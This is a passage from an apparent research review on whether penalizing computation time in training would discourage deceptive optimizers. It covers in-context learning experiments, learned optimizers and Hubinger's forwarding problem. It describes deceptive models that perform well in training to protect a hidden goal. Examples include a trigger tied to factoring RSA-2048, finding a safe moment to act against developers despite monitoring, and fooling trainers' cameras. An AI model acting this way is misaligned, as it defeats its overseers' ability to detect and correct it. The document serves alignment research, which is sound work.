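A time limit can enter through the training tasks. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the output of random computer programs so that they would learn to predict roughly as Solomonoff's prior does. Some random programs never stop, so their computable version of the prior cuts off every program after a fixed number of steps. If the limit were 2^15 steps, the 45-bit calendar formula would still produce its weekdays, but the 40-bit counting program, which needs 2^20 steps, would not. The sequence of weekdays would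 then turn up about 33 times less often, because only the longer program would contribute to it.

In the ideal case, a network trained on such data assigns higher probability to sequences that some short program can produce within the limit. This is a mild preference for speed, since only length matters among programs that meet the limit. The preference also applies to the programs that produced the data, and the network may use quite different computations to predict that data. The proof assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent the ideal predictor. In practice, the largest transformers and the largest LSTMs, an older recurrent type of network, matched the best possible predictor on simpler data, in which the next symbol depended on a varying number of earlier ones.

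Trained networks depart from Ortega's ideal. Deora and colleagues varied the share of simple sequences in training from 10% to 90%. The networks learned the simple kind of rule even when it was rare, but they had more trouble learning the complex kind as it became rarer, and tended to fall back on the simple one. LSTMs needed much more capacity than transformers to choose correctly. A network trained on sequences that depended on one or three symbols also did poorly on sequences that depended on two, and its predictions did not clearly follow any of the available statistics.

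Elmoznino and colleagues found a more drastic failure on an unfamiliar task. GPT-4, given a description of Mastermind and some examples, predicted the feedback on new guesses worse than a method that ignored the guess and used only how often each answer had come up. A much smaller network trained on Mastermind did far better. An inner learner's preferences may therefore be a poor guide to what it does far from its training tasks, though this result is weak evidence about today's models.

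### Stored solutions and general rules

Deora and colleagues drew every training sequence from a new task, so there was nothing to memorize. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, used a limited set of training tasks instead. In one setting, there are several urns, each with its own mix of coloured balls, and the network sees a series of draws from one urn and has to predict the next. It can store all the training urns and work out which one the draws probably come from, but this fails on new urns. Alternatively, it can estimate the mix from the draws alone, which works on new urns too.

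With few urns, the transformers behaved like the method that uses stored urns, and with many, like the general method. Hubinger expected this pattern, arguing that learning becomes more efficient than storing once there are enough tasks. With an intermediate number of urns, networks started close to the general method and moved to the stored urns as training went on. The same happened in linear regression and in a classification task.

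Wurgaft and colleagues account for both effects with one formula. After N training steps, a network's preference for the stored solutions, measured as the logarithm of the odds, is

preference = γ × N^(1 − α) × (advantage in accuracy) − (extra complexity)

The advantage in accuracy is how much better the stored solutions predict the training tasks. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each method needs and taking the smallest file size. They raised each size to a power, β, to account for how hard the method is for a transformer to implement. At first the complexity term dominates, so the network uses the general method. The accuracy term grows with training, but slowly. If α were 0.5, training for 100 times as many steps would make it ten times larger. The formula also predicts that doubling the number of tasks more than doubles the time before memorization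 takes over, and the researchers confirmed this.

With only α, β and γ fitted to the data, the formula predicted the networks' outputs very closely, accounting for 97% of the variation on average in linear regression. This shows that complexity strongly influences what a network learns to do with its input. The fitted power β fell exponentially as the networks got wider, so larger networks may prefer simple solutions less strongly, at least where memorizing is possible. In the setting with new tasks at every step, Deora and colleagues found that larger networks still preferred the simple rule and learned to do so sooner.

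The complexity term measures file size, not running time, but here the method that stores more is also slower on an ordinary computer. It has to compare the draws with each of 1,000 stored urns, while the general method only counts colours. A formula with running time in place of file size might also fit fairly well, so the experiment doesn't show whether file size or running time explains which method the networks use.

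*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of work on specialized and general models, cites a proof by Azizian and Hasan that the choice of training tasks involves a trade-off. A broad distribution makes the inner learner more robust when the tasks change, but the learner then needs more examples to settle on a rule. Adding tasks with fast solutions in the hope of creating a preference for speed could involve a similar trade-off.

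### Networks that search quickly

There is good evidence that transformers learn fast searches, as expected from Hubinger's argument. The number of layers sets a hard limit on how many operations a transformer can perform in sequence, and in linear regression transformers use their layers very efficiently.

Researchers had proposed that transformers learn from examples by gradient descent, with each layer improving the solution by one small downhill step. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, tested this by comparing the predictions after each layer with the successive steps of known methods. The predictions improved much faster than under gradient descent, and at a rate similar to iterative Newton's method, which also accounts for how quickly the slope changes. Each middle layer made about as much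 progress as three Newton steps, and some layers made as much as hundreds of gradient descent steps.

The difference between the two methods depends on how unevenly the inputs vary. Mathematicians measure this by the condition number, κ, which is 1 if the inputs vary equally in all directions. To bring the error down to ε, the methods need roughly

gradient descent: κ × log(1/ε) steps

iterative Newton: log(κ) + log(log(1/ε)) steps

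If κ is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, gradient descent needs about 14,000 steps and Newton's method about 10, leaving out constant factors. Each Newton step takes more work because it multiplies whole matrices. With 20 features, it takes around 16,000 multiplications, compared with 400 for a step of gradient descent. Newton's method still needs fewer multiplications in total, about 160,000 compared with 5.5 million. Fu and colleagues also found that uneven inputs hardly slowed the transformers down, as expected if they use something like Newton's method.

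Similar progress doesn't prove that a network performs the same calculation, and Fu and colleagues mention later work in which a variant of gradient descent converges just as fast. The search is fast whichever method the network uses. Progress slowed in the later layers, which the researchers attribute to a lack of incentive for further precision once the error was tiny.

None of this shows whether a fast search finds slow solutions, because the solution here is a list of weights, one per feature. The search can find better or worse weights, but with 20 features, applying them always takes 20 multiplications, whether the search took ten steps or 14,000.

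The same is true in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), which does vary the time available for the search. Its networks apply the same layer 5, 10 or 20 times to learn from 60 examples with 20 features how to divide inputs into two classes. In the accompanying theory, each pass corresponds to one step of a form of gradient descent. Networks with fewer passes, and so less time to search, trained more slowly and found less accurate solutions, but those solutions took just as long to apply.

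Elmoznino and colleagues found a related limit when they compared transformers with ordinary training, in which a small network adjusts its weights. The transformers predicted new cases better on every task when there were few examples, but with many examples ordinary training caught up, and it did better on Mastermind. They point out that a transformer has to do all its learning in a single pass, whereas ordinary training can take as long as it needs. A tight limit on the search can therefore leave a solution too crude for the data, which is a different fault from the slowness that worries Hubinger.

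*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) examines a choice between algorithms that do differ in speed. It covers dozens of transformers that, like the ones for logistic regression, reuse one block of layers many times. They must combine a long sequence of operations, such as rearrangements of a few objects, into a single result. A parallel method combines neighbouring operations in pairs, then repeats this on the results, so 64 operations take six rounds. A serial method combines them one at a time and needs up to 64 rounds.

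Standard transformers, which have separate parameters for each layer, learned the parallel method. When the layers had to share parameters, the networks learned a serial method instead. Sharing parameters makes a network's description much shorter, so pressure towards a short description seems to have led to an algorithm that needs more steps. The comparison included networks that looped without sharing parameters, which makes it more likely that the sharing was responsible.

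The outer learner was still choosing between programs here, and no inner search was involved, but the result shows that a preference for short descriptions can produce slow algorithms in real networks, as it does with the weekday programs. The study also found that training history affects which algorithm a network uses. When the researchers changed the number of loops gradually, the network kept the algorithm it had already learned in all four runs, whereas the algorithm learned by networks trained from scratch depended on chance. An algorithm may therefore persist under a time limit that would not have selected it.

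### Networks that train other networks

A learned optimizer is a network that trains other networks, replacing the hand-written rule that normally adjusts a network's weights at each step of training. The learned optimizer does the searching, and the network it trains is the solution it finds. Researchers can inspect both, and they can choose exactly what the outer learner scores when it trains the optimizer.

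Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, trained optimizers to produce small image classifiers with about 20,000 weights, over 10,000 training steps. They used two scores, the classifier's average error on its training images and its average error on separate validation images. The second score rewards an optimizer for producing classifiers that work on new images, much as Elmoznino's networks did better when their training scored new labels. According to Metz and colleagues, nobody had trained an optimizer of this kind against validation error before. On the type of task it was trained for, their optimizer reached a lower error on test images than standard hand-written rules.

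The optimizer was also faster in actual computing time, although the outer learner's score counted only errors and did not penalize time. The researchers had kept the optimizer small, with a single hidden layer of 32 units and about 1,000 parameters. It has to run once for each of the classifier's 20,000 weights, so it adds about 20 million multiplications to each training step. They had also chosen a type of classifier that uses each weight many times per image, which makes the optimizer's share of the work relatively small. These design choices kept each step fast, and training improved how much the optimizer achieved per step.

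Scoring an optimizer by its average error over the whole of training rewards fast progress. Suppose two optimizers start at an error of 2. The first lowers the error steadily to 0.5 in 1,000 steps, and the second lowers it steadily to 0.4 in 5,000 steps. Neither improves after that. Over 10,000 steps, the first averages 0.575 and the second 0.8. An outer learner that scores the average selects the first optimizer, although the second produces a better classifier. If it scored only the final error, it would select the second. This resembles Hubinger's hurried programmer, except that the result is less accurate instead of slower.

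Metz and colleagues showed that the result can depend heavily on how long a stretch of training the outer learner looks at. In one experiment, the outer learner adjusted only the step size of Adam, a standard hand-written optimizer, starting near the best value. Each run lasted 10,000 steps, and the outer learner calculated its adjustments from stretches of that length or shorter. When the stretches were very short, it moved the step size away from the best value and made the results worse. The adjustments it calculated on short stretches pointed, on the whole, in the opposite direction from the correct ones. With stretches of 1,000 or 10,000 steps, it found a larger step size that worked better.

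In every case, the outer learner was supposed to minimize the error over the whole run. If even a score for accuracy can fail in this way, a designer couldn't assume that a penalty on the found solution's running time would work as intended just because it is in the score. The training method would also have to trace each change in the optimizer through to its effect on the finished network.

Later work has greatly reduced the computation needed for the outer training. The abstract of *Celo2*, by Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, reports that an earlier optimizer called VeLO took 4,000 months of computing on specialized chips to train, about ten times as much as the language model GPT-3, and did not work on tasks beyond 600 million parameters. The paper's own optimizer took 4.5 hours to train on a graphics processor and could train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. This makes experiments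 with different outer scores far more practical than they were in 2019.

It is easy to confuse the computation needed to train the optimizer, the computation the optimizer uses at each step, and the computation the finished network uses to answer. *Celo2* reduces the computation needed to train the optimizer, and the optimizer of Metz and colleagues reduces its own total computation over all its steps. Neither saving extends to the finished network, because an optimizer that only adjusts weights can't change how many operations the network performs. To find out whether a speed penalty carries over to the network, researchers would have to let the optimizer influence the network's size or let the network stop early. They would then compare optimizers trained with an outer score that counts the network's running time to optimizers trained with one that doesn't.

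### Reasoning models and the programs they write

Reasoning models, language models that write a long chain of thought before answering, could provide a much closer test. When such a model writes a program, the reasoning is the search and the program is the solution it finds. Unlike a list of weights, a program can be slow, and its running time is easy to measure.

A penalty on the length of a model's reasoning applies only to its search for a solution. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model needs 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning to find a correct program that runs for 90 seconds, and 60,000 tokens to find one that runs for 5. At one penalty point per 1,000 tokens, the slow program gets 20 points and the fast one gets 60, so the model does better by stopping at the slow program. If the developer adds a point for each second the program runs, the totals are 110 and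 65, and the model does better by reasoning for longer. A developer who saw only that reasoning had become shorter and accuracy had not changed would therefore be unable to tell whether the programs had become faster, slower or neither.

Testing whether a penalty on long reasoning affects the speed of the programs a model writes would take at least four versions of the same model: one rewarded only for correct programs, one also penalized for long reasoning, one also rewarded for fast programs, and one trained with both additions. Researchers would have to compare the programs problem by problem. If a model penalized for long reasoning gave up on the hardest problems, its average running time could fall because the average would no longer include the slow programs those problems need. Researchers would also have to time the programs on larger inputs than the ones used in training, since a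 slow method can look fast on small inputs.

Even the model rewarded only for correctness would probably face some pressure towards speed. Programming contests usually set a time limit and count a program that exceeds it as incorrect, so a model trained on their problems is rewarded only for programs that run fast enough. Human programmers also care about speed, and a language model learns from a great deal of their code. Under the theory of Ortega and colleagues, it should then assign high probability to fast methods wherever people commonly use them. If its programs were fast, the cause could be the examples it learned from, the time limits, or a penalty on its reasoning. Isolating the effect of the penalty would require a comparison in which the examples and time limits stayed the same.

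## Whether a simple found solution would be deceptive

Even if an inner search favours simple solutions, speed penalties lose their value against deception only if those solutions are likely to be deceptive. Many clearly aren't. A junk filter that counts suspicious words has no goal to hide, and neither do the simple rules that transformers learned from examples in the experiments above. Hubinger's argument, however, concerns tasks so hard that the shortest program that does them well is an optimizer.

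### From short programs to deceptive ones

An optimizer can be short because it replaces a long list of good responses with a goal and a procedure for finding them. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the transcript of a talk by Hubinger, divides such a program into knowledge of the world, a planning procedure and a goal. Every program that does well on a hard task needs similar knowledge and a similar procedure, so the shortest program is the one with the shortest goal.

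The designers' goal may take many more bits to write out than "collect gold coins forever". A program with the gold-coin goal can still do well in training if it understands that training changes programs that perform badly, because it will then do what the designers want for now and collect coins later. Almost any long-term goal leads to the same behaviour, and many of these goals are shorter than the designers'. The more complicated the designers' goal is, the more bits a deceptive program saves.

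Hubinger assumes that training is varied enough for every successful program to understand what the designers want and how training works. He also warns in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that the argument doesn't straightforwardly apply to real machine learning. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, finds discussions of simplicity "often problematically vague". He expects a simple goal to reduce a model's complexity very little, because a sophisticated model already has a concept such as "what humans would approve of" and its goal only has to point to that concept.

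The assumption that a solution can draw on knowledge of how training works is harder to satisfy in an inner search. A short solution can do this only if the knowledge is stored elsewhere in the program, much as a short script can call a large library. If the search builds its solutions from scratch, each solution has to contain the knowledge itself, so it is no longer short.

### What the solution would be deceiving

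A found solution could deceive the inner search that selects it, the outer training process, or both. A solution that deceived only the inner search would do well on the search's tests and then behave differently once the program ran it. In the mail program, such a classifier would fit the 200 marked messages and deliberately misjudge the new one. But the outer learner scores the judgement on the new message, and if such misjudgements happened often in training, the outer learner would select a different search. A deceptive solution that survives training therefore has to behave well under the outer learner's scoring too.

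It is less clear why a found solution would deceive the outer learner. An ordinary deceptive model behaves well so that training won't change its goal, which its parameters encode. A found solution exists only while the search program runs, and training adjusts that program, not the solution. The solution would have a reason to protect the program only if its goal extended to later runs, for instance because the same search would then produce more solutions with that goal.

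If a search reliably produces solutions with the same unwanted goal, the search itself is at fault. Hubinger makes a similar point in a footnote to *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, suggesting that the learned search process might be dangerous, in addition to the learned objective.

Hubinger's proof defines "deceptive" broadly enough to include policies that never reason about training. This makes his conclusion easier to reach but weakens the original case for speed penalties, because a solution that fails on new inputs without having schemed beforehand does no extra reasoning that a penalty could remove.

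### Three optimizers compared

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues that a penalty on running time, combined with the simplicity preference that training already has, would favour honest optimizers. Its anonymous author compares three kinds:

- The honest optimizer stores a guide to the training goal and pursues that goal.
- The simple deceptive optimizer stores only a simple goal of its own. In every run it has to work out that it should do well in training, and what training rewards.
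- The fast deceptive optimizer stores both goals and checks which one to pursue. It might look for the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number too hard to factor during training, and pursue its own goal once it finds them.

The post gives formulas for the length and running time of each of the three. The table uses invented figures in those formulas and leaves out what all three share, including a million steps spent on the task itself.

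| Component | Honest | Simple deceptive | Fast deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide to the training goal | 300 bits, 100 steps | – | 300 bits, 100 steps |
| Simple goal of its own | – | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| Connecting the task to the outside world and planning there | – | 30 bits, 5,000 steps | – |
| Working out the training goal | – | 10,000 steps | – |
| Checking whether training is over | – | – | 40 bits, 50 steps |
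| Total | 300 bits, 100 steps | 50 bits, 15,000 steps | 360 bits, 150 steps |

The fast deceptive optimizer is both longer and slower than the honest one, so the outer learner favors the honest one however it weighs length against time. According to the post, the deceptive optimizer could still arise if a network acquired a bad goal early in training, before it understood its situation, and then kept that goal.

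The simple deceptive optimizer is 250 bits shorter than the honest one but takes 14,900 more steps. It therefore wins if

value of the bits it saves > penalty for the steps it adds

The post has the inequality the other way round, apparently by mistake. With these figures, a proportional penalty favours the honest optimizer if it adds more than one bit per 60 steps. The speed prior in the strict sense does not favour it, because with a million shared steps, the extra reasoning lengthens the run by only 1.5%, which adds about 0.02 bits to the score. So the post's conclusion depends on a much harsher penalty than the one its title suggests.

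The author expects storing a fact to take less effort than working it out again, because working it out means considering several candidates, but calls this intuition vague. A commenter replied that a competent optimizer might work out the training goal with hardly any extra effort. The author answered that an honest optimizer could then do the same by storing the goal "find out what is wanted here and do it". If that goal took 60 bits, the simple deceptive optimizer would save only 10 bits and would still have to plan for the outside world.

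Another commenter described an AI system that guards diamonds and learns to fool the cameras its trainers use to check on the diamonds. The author agreed that the argument doesn't cover this case, because the system isn't secretly pursuing some other goal. The argument also doesn't rule out a simple goal that fits the training tasks but fails elsewhere, which the author still finds very worrying.

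### The same comparison in an inner search

Which optimizer an inner search finds depends on how it weighs length against running time. The rule derived earlier from Christiano's examples gives a rough estimate of that weighting. Brute-force search counts each doubling of running time as one bit, so it would reach the simple deceptive optimizer long before the honest one. A much better search, with a *b* of 0.01, counts each doubling as 100 bits, but the deceptive optimizer's extra reasoning then adds only about 2 bits, far less than the 250 bits it saves by being simpler.

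The result changes if the task takes 1,000 steps instead of a million. The simple deceptive optimizer then runs for 16,000 steps and the honest one for 1,100. The difference is almost four doublings, or about 386 bits, so the better search reaches the honest optimizer first. An inner search could therefore favour honest solutions on easy tasks and deceptive ones on hard tasks, where the deceptive reasoning is a small part of the work. Hubinger makes the related prediction in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that a penalty on average running time would prevent deception on inputs with an easy, direct solution, but not necessarily on those that require complex reasoning anyway.

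The post acknowledges a danger with nested search. If each search could find a faster one inside it, working facts out again might take less time at every level, and there would be no fixed trade-off between length and time. The author doubts this will happen. The outer learner could probably have found the better search itself with a little more effort, and a search would have to detect within a single run that it should hand over to another. There also seem to be no examples in nature or human development. But these doubts are mostly about longer chains of searches, and a single inner search with a different trade-off is enough to change the comparison.

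### Honest counterparts

In *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!*, Paul Colognese defines misbehaviour as a use of computation that doesn't contribute to good performance. He hopes that every misbehaving program has an honest counterpart, which does the same useful work but does nothing where the other would misbehave. The counterpart would perform equally well with less computation, so a penalty on average computation would favour it.

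This works well against the fast deceptive optimizer, because removing its check and its secret goal leaves an honest program. The simple deceptive optimizer is a harder case because it works out what to do in training only by reasoning about its own goal. An honest counterpart without that reasoning needs a stored guide instead, which makes it faster but longer. An inner search that favours short programs may stop before reaching it.

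Colognese concedes that the fastest program could be a search that favours deceptive models if that search doesn't consider a diverse enough range of candidates, but he thinks this is unlikely. Diversity may still not be enough, because a search that stops at the first adequate candidate never compares it with an honest counterpart further down the list.

He adds that tests for deception during training strengthen the penalty's effect, because a deceptive program must then use computation to pass them. An inner search could in principle test its candidates too, but an outer learner that penalizes total time would favour a search that skipped these tests unless they improved its results.

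### Stored conclusions

All these comparisons assume that a deceptive optimizer repeats its reasoning in every run. Hubinger objects in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that a model with memory could store its conclusion instead.

Suppose the simple deceptive optimizer reasons for 15,000 steps once and uses the result in 1,000 runs. The reasoning then adds an average of only 15 steps per run, and looking up the result takes about as long as reading the honest optimizer's guide. The deceptive program is still 250 bits shorter, because the conclusion is stored in its memory, not its code. To favour the honest optimizer, the penalty would now have to be about 17 bits per step, roughly a thousand times heavier than before.

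If the conclusion is in the network's parameters instead, this advantage shrinks. Carlsmith points out that a stored conclusion may take up the same sort of space as a more complicated goal. Training might also keep the conclusion "do well in training", since it produces good behaviour, and remove the goal that led to it, in which case the model would no longer be deceptive. He also notes that a deceptive model can't store the answer to whether now is a good time to act against its developers, so it may have to check repeatedly.

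The anonymous post accepts that its argument may fail once a network has memory that lasts from one training episode to the next, and recommends avoiding such memory. A commenter suggested penalizing thinking time per chess move or per predicted word instead. This would keep a speed penalty meaningful over a long episode but would not stop the model from reusing its conclusions.

A found solution that the program discards after each run can't store anything between runs, so it has to repeat any deceptive reasoning each time. But a speed penalty also affects this kind of solution least.

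### How much the extra reasoning costs

Carlsmith separates the reasoning a model needs to decide to do well in training from the reasoning it needs to find a safe moment to act. He finds it plausible that the decision is easy. Finding a safe moment could be much harder if developers monitor the model closely and set traps. He compares it to planning a coup in a surveillance state whose police keep staging false opportunities. Sabotaging work during training would take still more reasoning, but a model can be deceptive without doing that.

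He also gives a rough estimate for a network that performs fewer than 10,000 operations in sequence. If deciding to do well takes at least ten of these operations, it uses about 0.1% of the available computation. Representing a more complicated goal might take 0.0001% of the parameters. He therefore guesses that the extra reasoning counts against deception more than the simpler goal counts in its favour.

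This comparison treats a percentage of computation and a percentage of parameters as if they were in the same units. Levin search would weigh them very differently. It counts 0.1% more running time the same as about 0.0014 bits of program length, whereas a millionth of a trillion-parameter network is a million parameters. So Carlsmith's estimate could be right about ordinary training and still be a poor guide to what an inner search would find.

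Carlsmith himself doesn't put much weight on the estimate. Other influences, such as when developers stop training or how much room a model has to write out its reasoning, could outweigh a difference this small. A heavier speed penalty would make the difference matter more, but Hubinger doubts that developers could apply one without hurting performance too much. He cites experiments on translation in which the smallest networks that fitted the training data did worst on new data. This is weaker evidence about speed than about size because, as a commenter under *Musings on the Speed Prior* pointed out, such experiments vary a network's width, which hardly affects its speed. Hubinger concedes there that penalizing depth might do less harm.

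*Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in nearly every condition, language models generated the fewest reasoning tokens when told to be truthful. This fits the idea that lying takes extra work. However, the models lied because they were told to, and the paper suggests that some of the extra reasoning may come from a conflict between the instructions to lie and the models' honesty training.

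*Think Before You Lie* (2026) tested models on moral dilemmas in which honesty had increasingly large downsides, and found they became more honest the longer they reasoned. It proposes that deceptive answers are unstable and further reasoning tends to move a model away from them. If so, a penalty on long reasoning could make some models less honest. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, had 18 models play simple games in which they could send each other messages. Every model misrepresented its actions in at least some conditions, and the models that reasoned better tended to do so more often. This correlation is between models, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that a given model becomes more honest when it reasons longer.

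None of the three studies examined a model that behaves well in training to protect a hidden goal, which is the case the speed penalty is meant to prevent. The studies do suggest that the amount of reasoning a lie takes depends on the situation and on what the model has learned to do by default.

### The premises on each side

Hubinger's conclusion requires the inner search to face tasks hard enough that the shortest solution is an optimizer. That solution must also have access to knowledge about training and a reason to act on it, and the benefit of a shorter goal must outweigh the time cost of deceptive reasoning in the search. The experiments on inner learners don't test these premises, because the solutions to their tasks are too simple to have goals. If "deceptive" covers any harmful failure to generalize, the argument needs much weaker premises, since ordinary failures of this kind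 are common.

The opposing case requires deceptive reasoning to take a noticeable share of the running time in every run, with no easy way to store its results. The speed penalty must also outweigh the bits that a simple goal saves, and the inner search must weigh time and length in a similar way. This last requirement is the forwarding property, which the anonymous post doesn't establish, but its author suggests measuring how long an optimizer takes to work out a given fact again, and expects models well short of human-level AI to be enough for the experiment.

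## Proposals to make the penalty carry through

In 2019, Hubinger posed the forwarding problem, which is to find a training criterion that the selected programs would also use in their own searches. In a footnote to *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, he calls this a machine-learning version of the tiling agents problem, which concerns AI systems that build their own successors. Such a system needs a successor that keeps the same standards and uses them to choose its own successor. In Hubinger's version, the training process is the builder and the learned search is the successor.

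### What a fixed point would be

A fixed point of an operation is anything the operation leaves unchanged. For example, halving a number and adding 3 leaves only 6 unchanged. In the forwarding problem, the operation takes the outer learner's preference over programs, finds the search program that scores best under it, and returns the preference that program uses to rank its own candidates. A fixed point here is a preference that comes back unchanged, so it would pass through any number of nested searches.

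To be useful, a fixed point would also have to penalize time heavily. If brute force is the only kind of inner search available, the speed prior is roughly a fixed point, but it puts too little weight on time to remove much deceptive reasoning.

One researcher suggested in 2022 that a fast inner search might on its own come to prefer speed, since penalizing duration is quick and easy. Timing a candidate is quick, but finding a faster one may not be, as the mail program showed.

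### Running many programs in turn

James Lucassen worked on the forwarding problem in 2022 under Hubinger's guidance and reported that almost nothing he tried had worked. He started from the idea that selecting for speed partly selects for simplicity, and vice versa. A fast search tends to settle for simple programs, and a simple search tends to favour fast ones. To run programs one after another, a search would need a stored list of those that never stop. Switching between them all requires no list and gives fast programs an advantage. Lucassen therefore hoped for a fixed point somewhere between pure speed and pure simplicity.

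His model of such a search is dovetailing, which in each round adds new programs to a list, shortest first, and runs every program on the list for a few more steps. Suppose the 1,000th program solves the problem in 5,000 steps and the 4,000th solves it in 1,000. If each round adds one program and runs each program on the list for one step, the slow solution finishes in about round 6,000 and the fast one in round 5,000. If each round still adds one program but runs each for ten steps, the slow solution finishes in round 1,500 and the fast one in round 4,100. The ratio of new programs to steps determines how strongly the search favours speed.

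Lucassen asked which ratio would score best if the outer learner judged these searches by their own length and running time. He found no general answer. Two searches that behave almost identically can differ in length, since a ratio of 1 to 1 takes almost no bits to write down and 99 to 100 takes about 13. Running time depends on where the solutions lie in the list, so a small change in the ratio can lead to a different solution. The available solutions would probably also differ at each further level of search.

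The model may not fit fast searches. Lucassen expected a heavy speed penalty to favour searches that use more knowledge of the problem. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* says dovetailing would be rare because switching between programs takes extra time and memory.

### Why a fixed point is hard to prove

The most familiar theorems that guarantee fixed points require a continuous operation, in which a small change in the input makes only a small change in the output. But the forwarding operation picks the single best-scoring search, so a tiny change in the outer learner's preference can make it pick a very different one.

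Suppose an outer learner selects an inner search with a weight of 1.5 on speed whenever the outer learner's own weight on speed is below 1, and one with a weight of 0.5 otherwise. The two weights can then never be equal. If a designer kept copying the inner search's weight into the outer learner, the outer learner's weight would alternate between 1.5 and 0.5 forever.

Other fixed-point theorems, such as Tarski's, require an ordering that the operation respects. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* calls this the typical approach for spaces of algorithms, but its author did not see how to apply it to programs that search. The author also considers a fixed point a very strong condition. A search can give up on one inner search and move on to another, so every inner search it might end up using would have to find a fastest solution first.

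### Circuits that cannot reuse results

Lucassen's next proposal addresses a weakness of minimal circuits. When the smallest circuit for several tasks is found, the part that handles one task may not be the smallest circuit for that task. Suppose a circuit has to answer two questions. Each answer can come from a shared calculation of 100 gates plus ten more gates, but the second question also has a separate solution that takes only 60. Using the shared calculation for both takes 120 gates in total, while using the separate solution for the second takes 170, so the smallest circuit overall leaves out the smaller solution to the second question.

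Lucassen would allow only trees, which are circuits where each gate sends its output to a single place, though the original inputs can still go to any number of places. A tree can't share the 100-gate calculation, so if both answers use it, the tree has to contain it twice.

| How the circuit gets the second answer | Gates in an ordinary circuit | Gates in a tree |
|---|---|---|
| From the shared calculation | 100 + 10 + 10 = 120 | 110 + 110 = 220 |
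| From the separate solution | 110 + 60 = 170 | 110 + 60 = 170 |

The smallest ordinary circuit uses 110 gates for the second answer, although 60 would be enough. The smallest tree uses the 60-gate solution, because replacing an unnecessarily large solution to either question with the smallest one would shrink the whole tree. The preference for small trees therefore seems to carry over to their parts.

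Lucassen offers this only as a sketch of a proof, and it has a gap. In Hubinger's proof, the circuit handles one task at a time and produces only one answer. If one task requires "x and y" and another requires "x and z", a tree can first select y or z based on the task, then combine it with x in a single gate. That gate serves both tasks without sending its output to two places. A large calculation could similarly serve several tasks, even if one of them has a smaller solution.

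The more practical problem is how large trees become. Ten multiplications can raise a number to the 1,024th power, because each one squares the previous result. In a tree, each squaring needs two separately calculated copies of the previous result, so the total is 1,023 multiplications.

Programs that learn depend heavily on reuse. Suppose the inner search in the mail program takes a million gates, and running the classifier uses the search's result in 1,000 places. A tree then needs 1,000 copies of the search, or about a billion gates. Stored answers don't need these copies, so the penalty pushes the outer learner towards something like a lookup table, which can't handle new cases. The program would then no longer search, so forwarding would hardly matter.

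Lucassen left open whether small trees rule out generalization. A commenter suggested training ordinary circuits but penalizing each for the size it would have as a tree. That size is easy to calculate, since a gate's tree size is one plus the sum of its inputs' tree sizes. The finished program could then reuse results when it runs, but the outer learner would still favor stored answers.

### Cheap tools for testing candidates

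Since a penalty affects the found solution only in proportion to its share of the total running time, Lucassen also looked for a way to increase that share. He divides the running time of a search as follows:

total = n × (m + f + l) + f*

Here n is the number of candidates, m is the time to generate one, f is the time to run it, l is the time to score the result, and f* is the time to run the chosen solution at the end. Suppose a search considers 1,000 candidates, taking 100 steps to generate each one, 1,000 to run it and 100 to score the result, and then runs the chosen solution for 1,000 steps. The total is 1,201,000 steps, and the final run accounts for less than 0.1% of it.

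Lucassen proposes giving the model a tool that runs a candidate on a large training set and returns only its average score. The outer learner penalizes computation inside the tool very lightly, which favors models that use it. The penalty can't be zero, because a candidate might itself contain a search, which would then go unpenalized. Lucassen would instead reduce the penalty further at each nested level.

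If the outer learner penalises the tool's work at 0.1% of the normal rate, the total falls to 102,100. Generating the candidates accounts for 100,000 of that, and the final run is still only about 1%. Lucassen points out that the discount could even make things worse. Doubling the speed of every candidate lowers the total by 42% without the discount, but by only about 1% with it. Most of the pressure is now on generating candidates quickly, which he expects to favour simple ones.

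A model could also disguise other calculations as candidates to reduce its speed penalty. And the developer has to choose the tool's training set, which is difficult when a task doesn't divide into known subtasks.

### Timing the program that the search writes

If the model wrote out the solution it found as a program, the outer learner could time that program separately. Lucassen imagines a model with two outputs, the first of which indicates whether the second is an answer or a program. If it is a program, the training system runs it on the task, and it can give either an answer or another program. This repeats until a program gives an answer, and the outer learner penalizes only the running time of that last program. A model that searches internally would be penalized for the entire search, so it does better by writing its solution out.

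The difficulty is deciding how much of the task the model should see while it writes the program. If it sees the whole task, it can work out the answer and write a program that prints it. In the mail example, the program might print "junk", which takes a single step. If the model sees none of the task, it can't adapt the program to the task.

A natural compromise in the mail task is to show the model the 200 marked messages and hold back the new one. Lucassen wanted a way to let a model write programs for a specific task without giving away the answer, but many tasks aren't divided into examples and a question.

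Penalising only the last program also lets the earlier ones be arbitrarily long and slow. A weak penalty on them would limit this, but it might favour searches that consider too few candidates and miss the fast ones. Lucassen thought the remaining problem might still be easier than finding a fixed point, because the earlier programs would only have to avoid ruling out fast solutions, and the outer learner could penalise the last program heavily.

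### Penalties that reach every part

Lucassen found both of the usual kinds of penalty inadequate. A small wasteful part adds little to a penalty on the average, and a penalty on the worst case or on circuit depth constrains only the hardest task. Neither does much to prevent stored answers. A penalty on the average even favours them, because it penalises programs that consider many candidates. A penalty on depth allows them, because a circuit can look up one of a million entries within a few dozen layers.

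A penalty on individual gates might avoid these gaps. *Training trace priors and speed priors* proposes penalizing a circuit for each gate whose output never changes during training, because a decision to misbehave might show up as a gate that is always off in training and switches on afterwards. But when a circuit searches, the solution it finds is stored as data, and the gates that run it also run the solutions to other tasks. The outputs of those gates can vary throughout training, so the penalty can miss a check within one solution that was never true during training.

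### Subtracting the time spent searching

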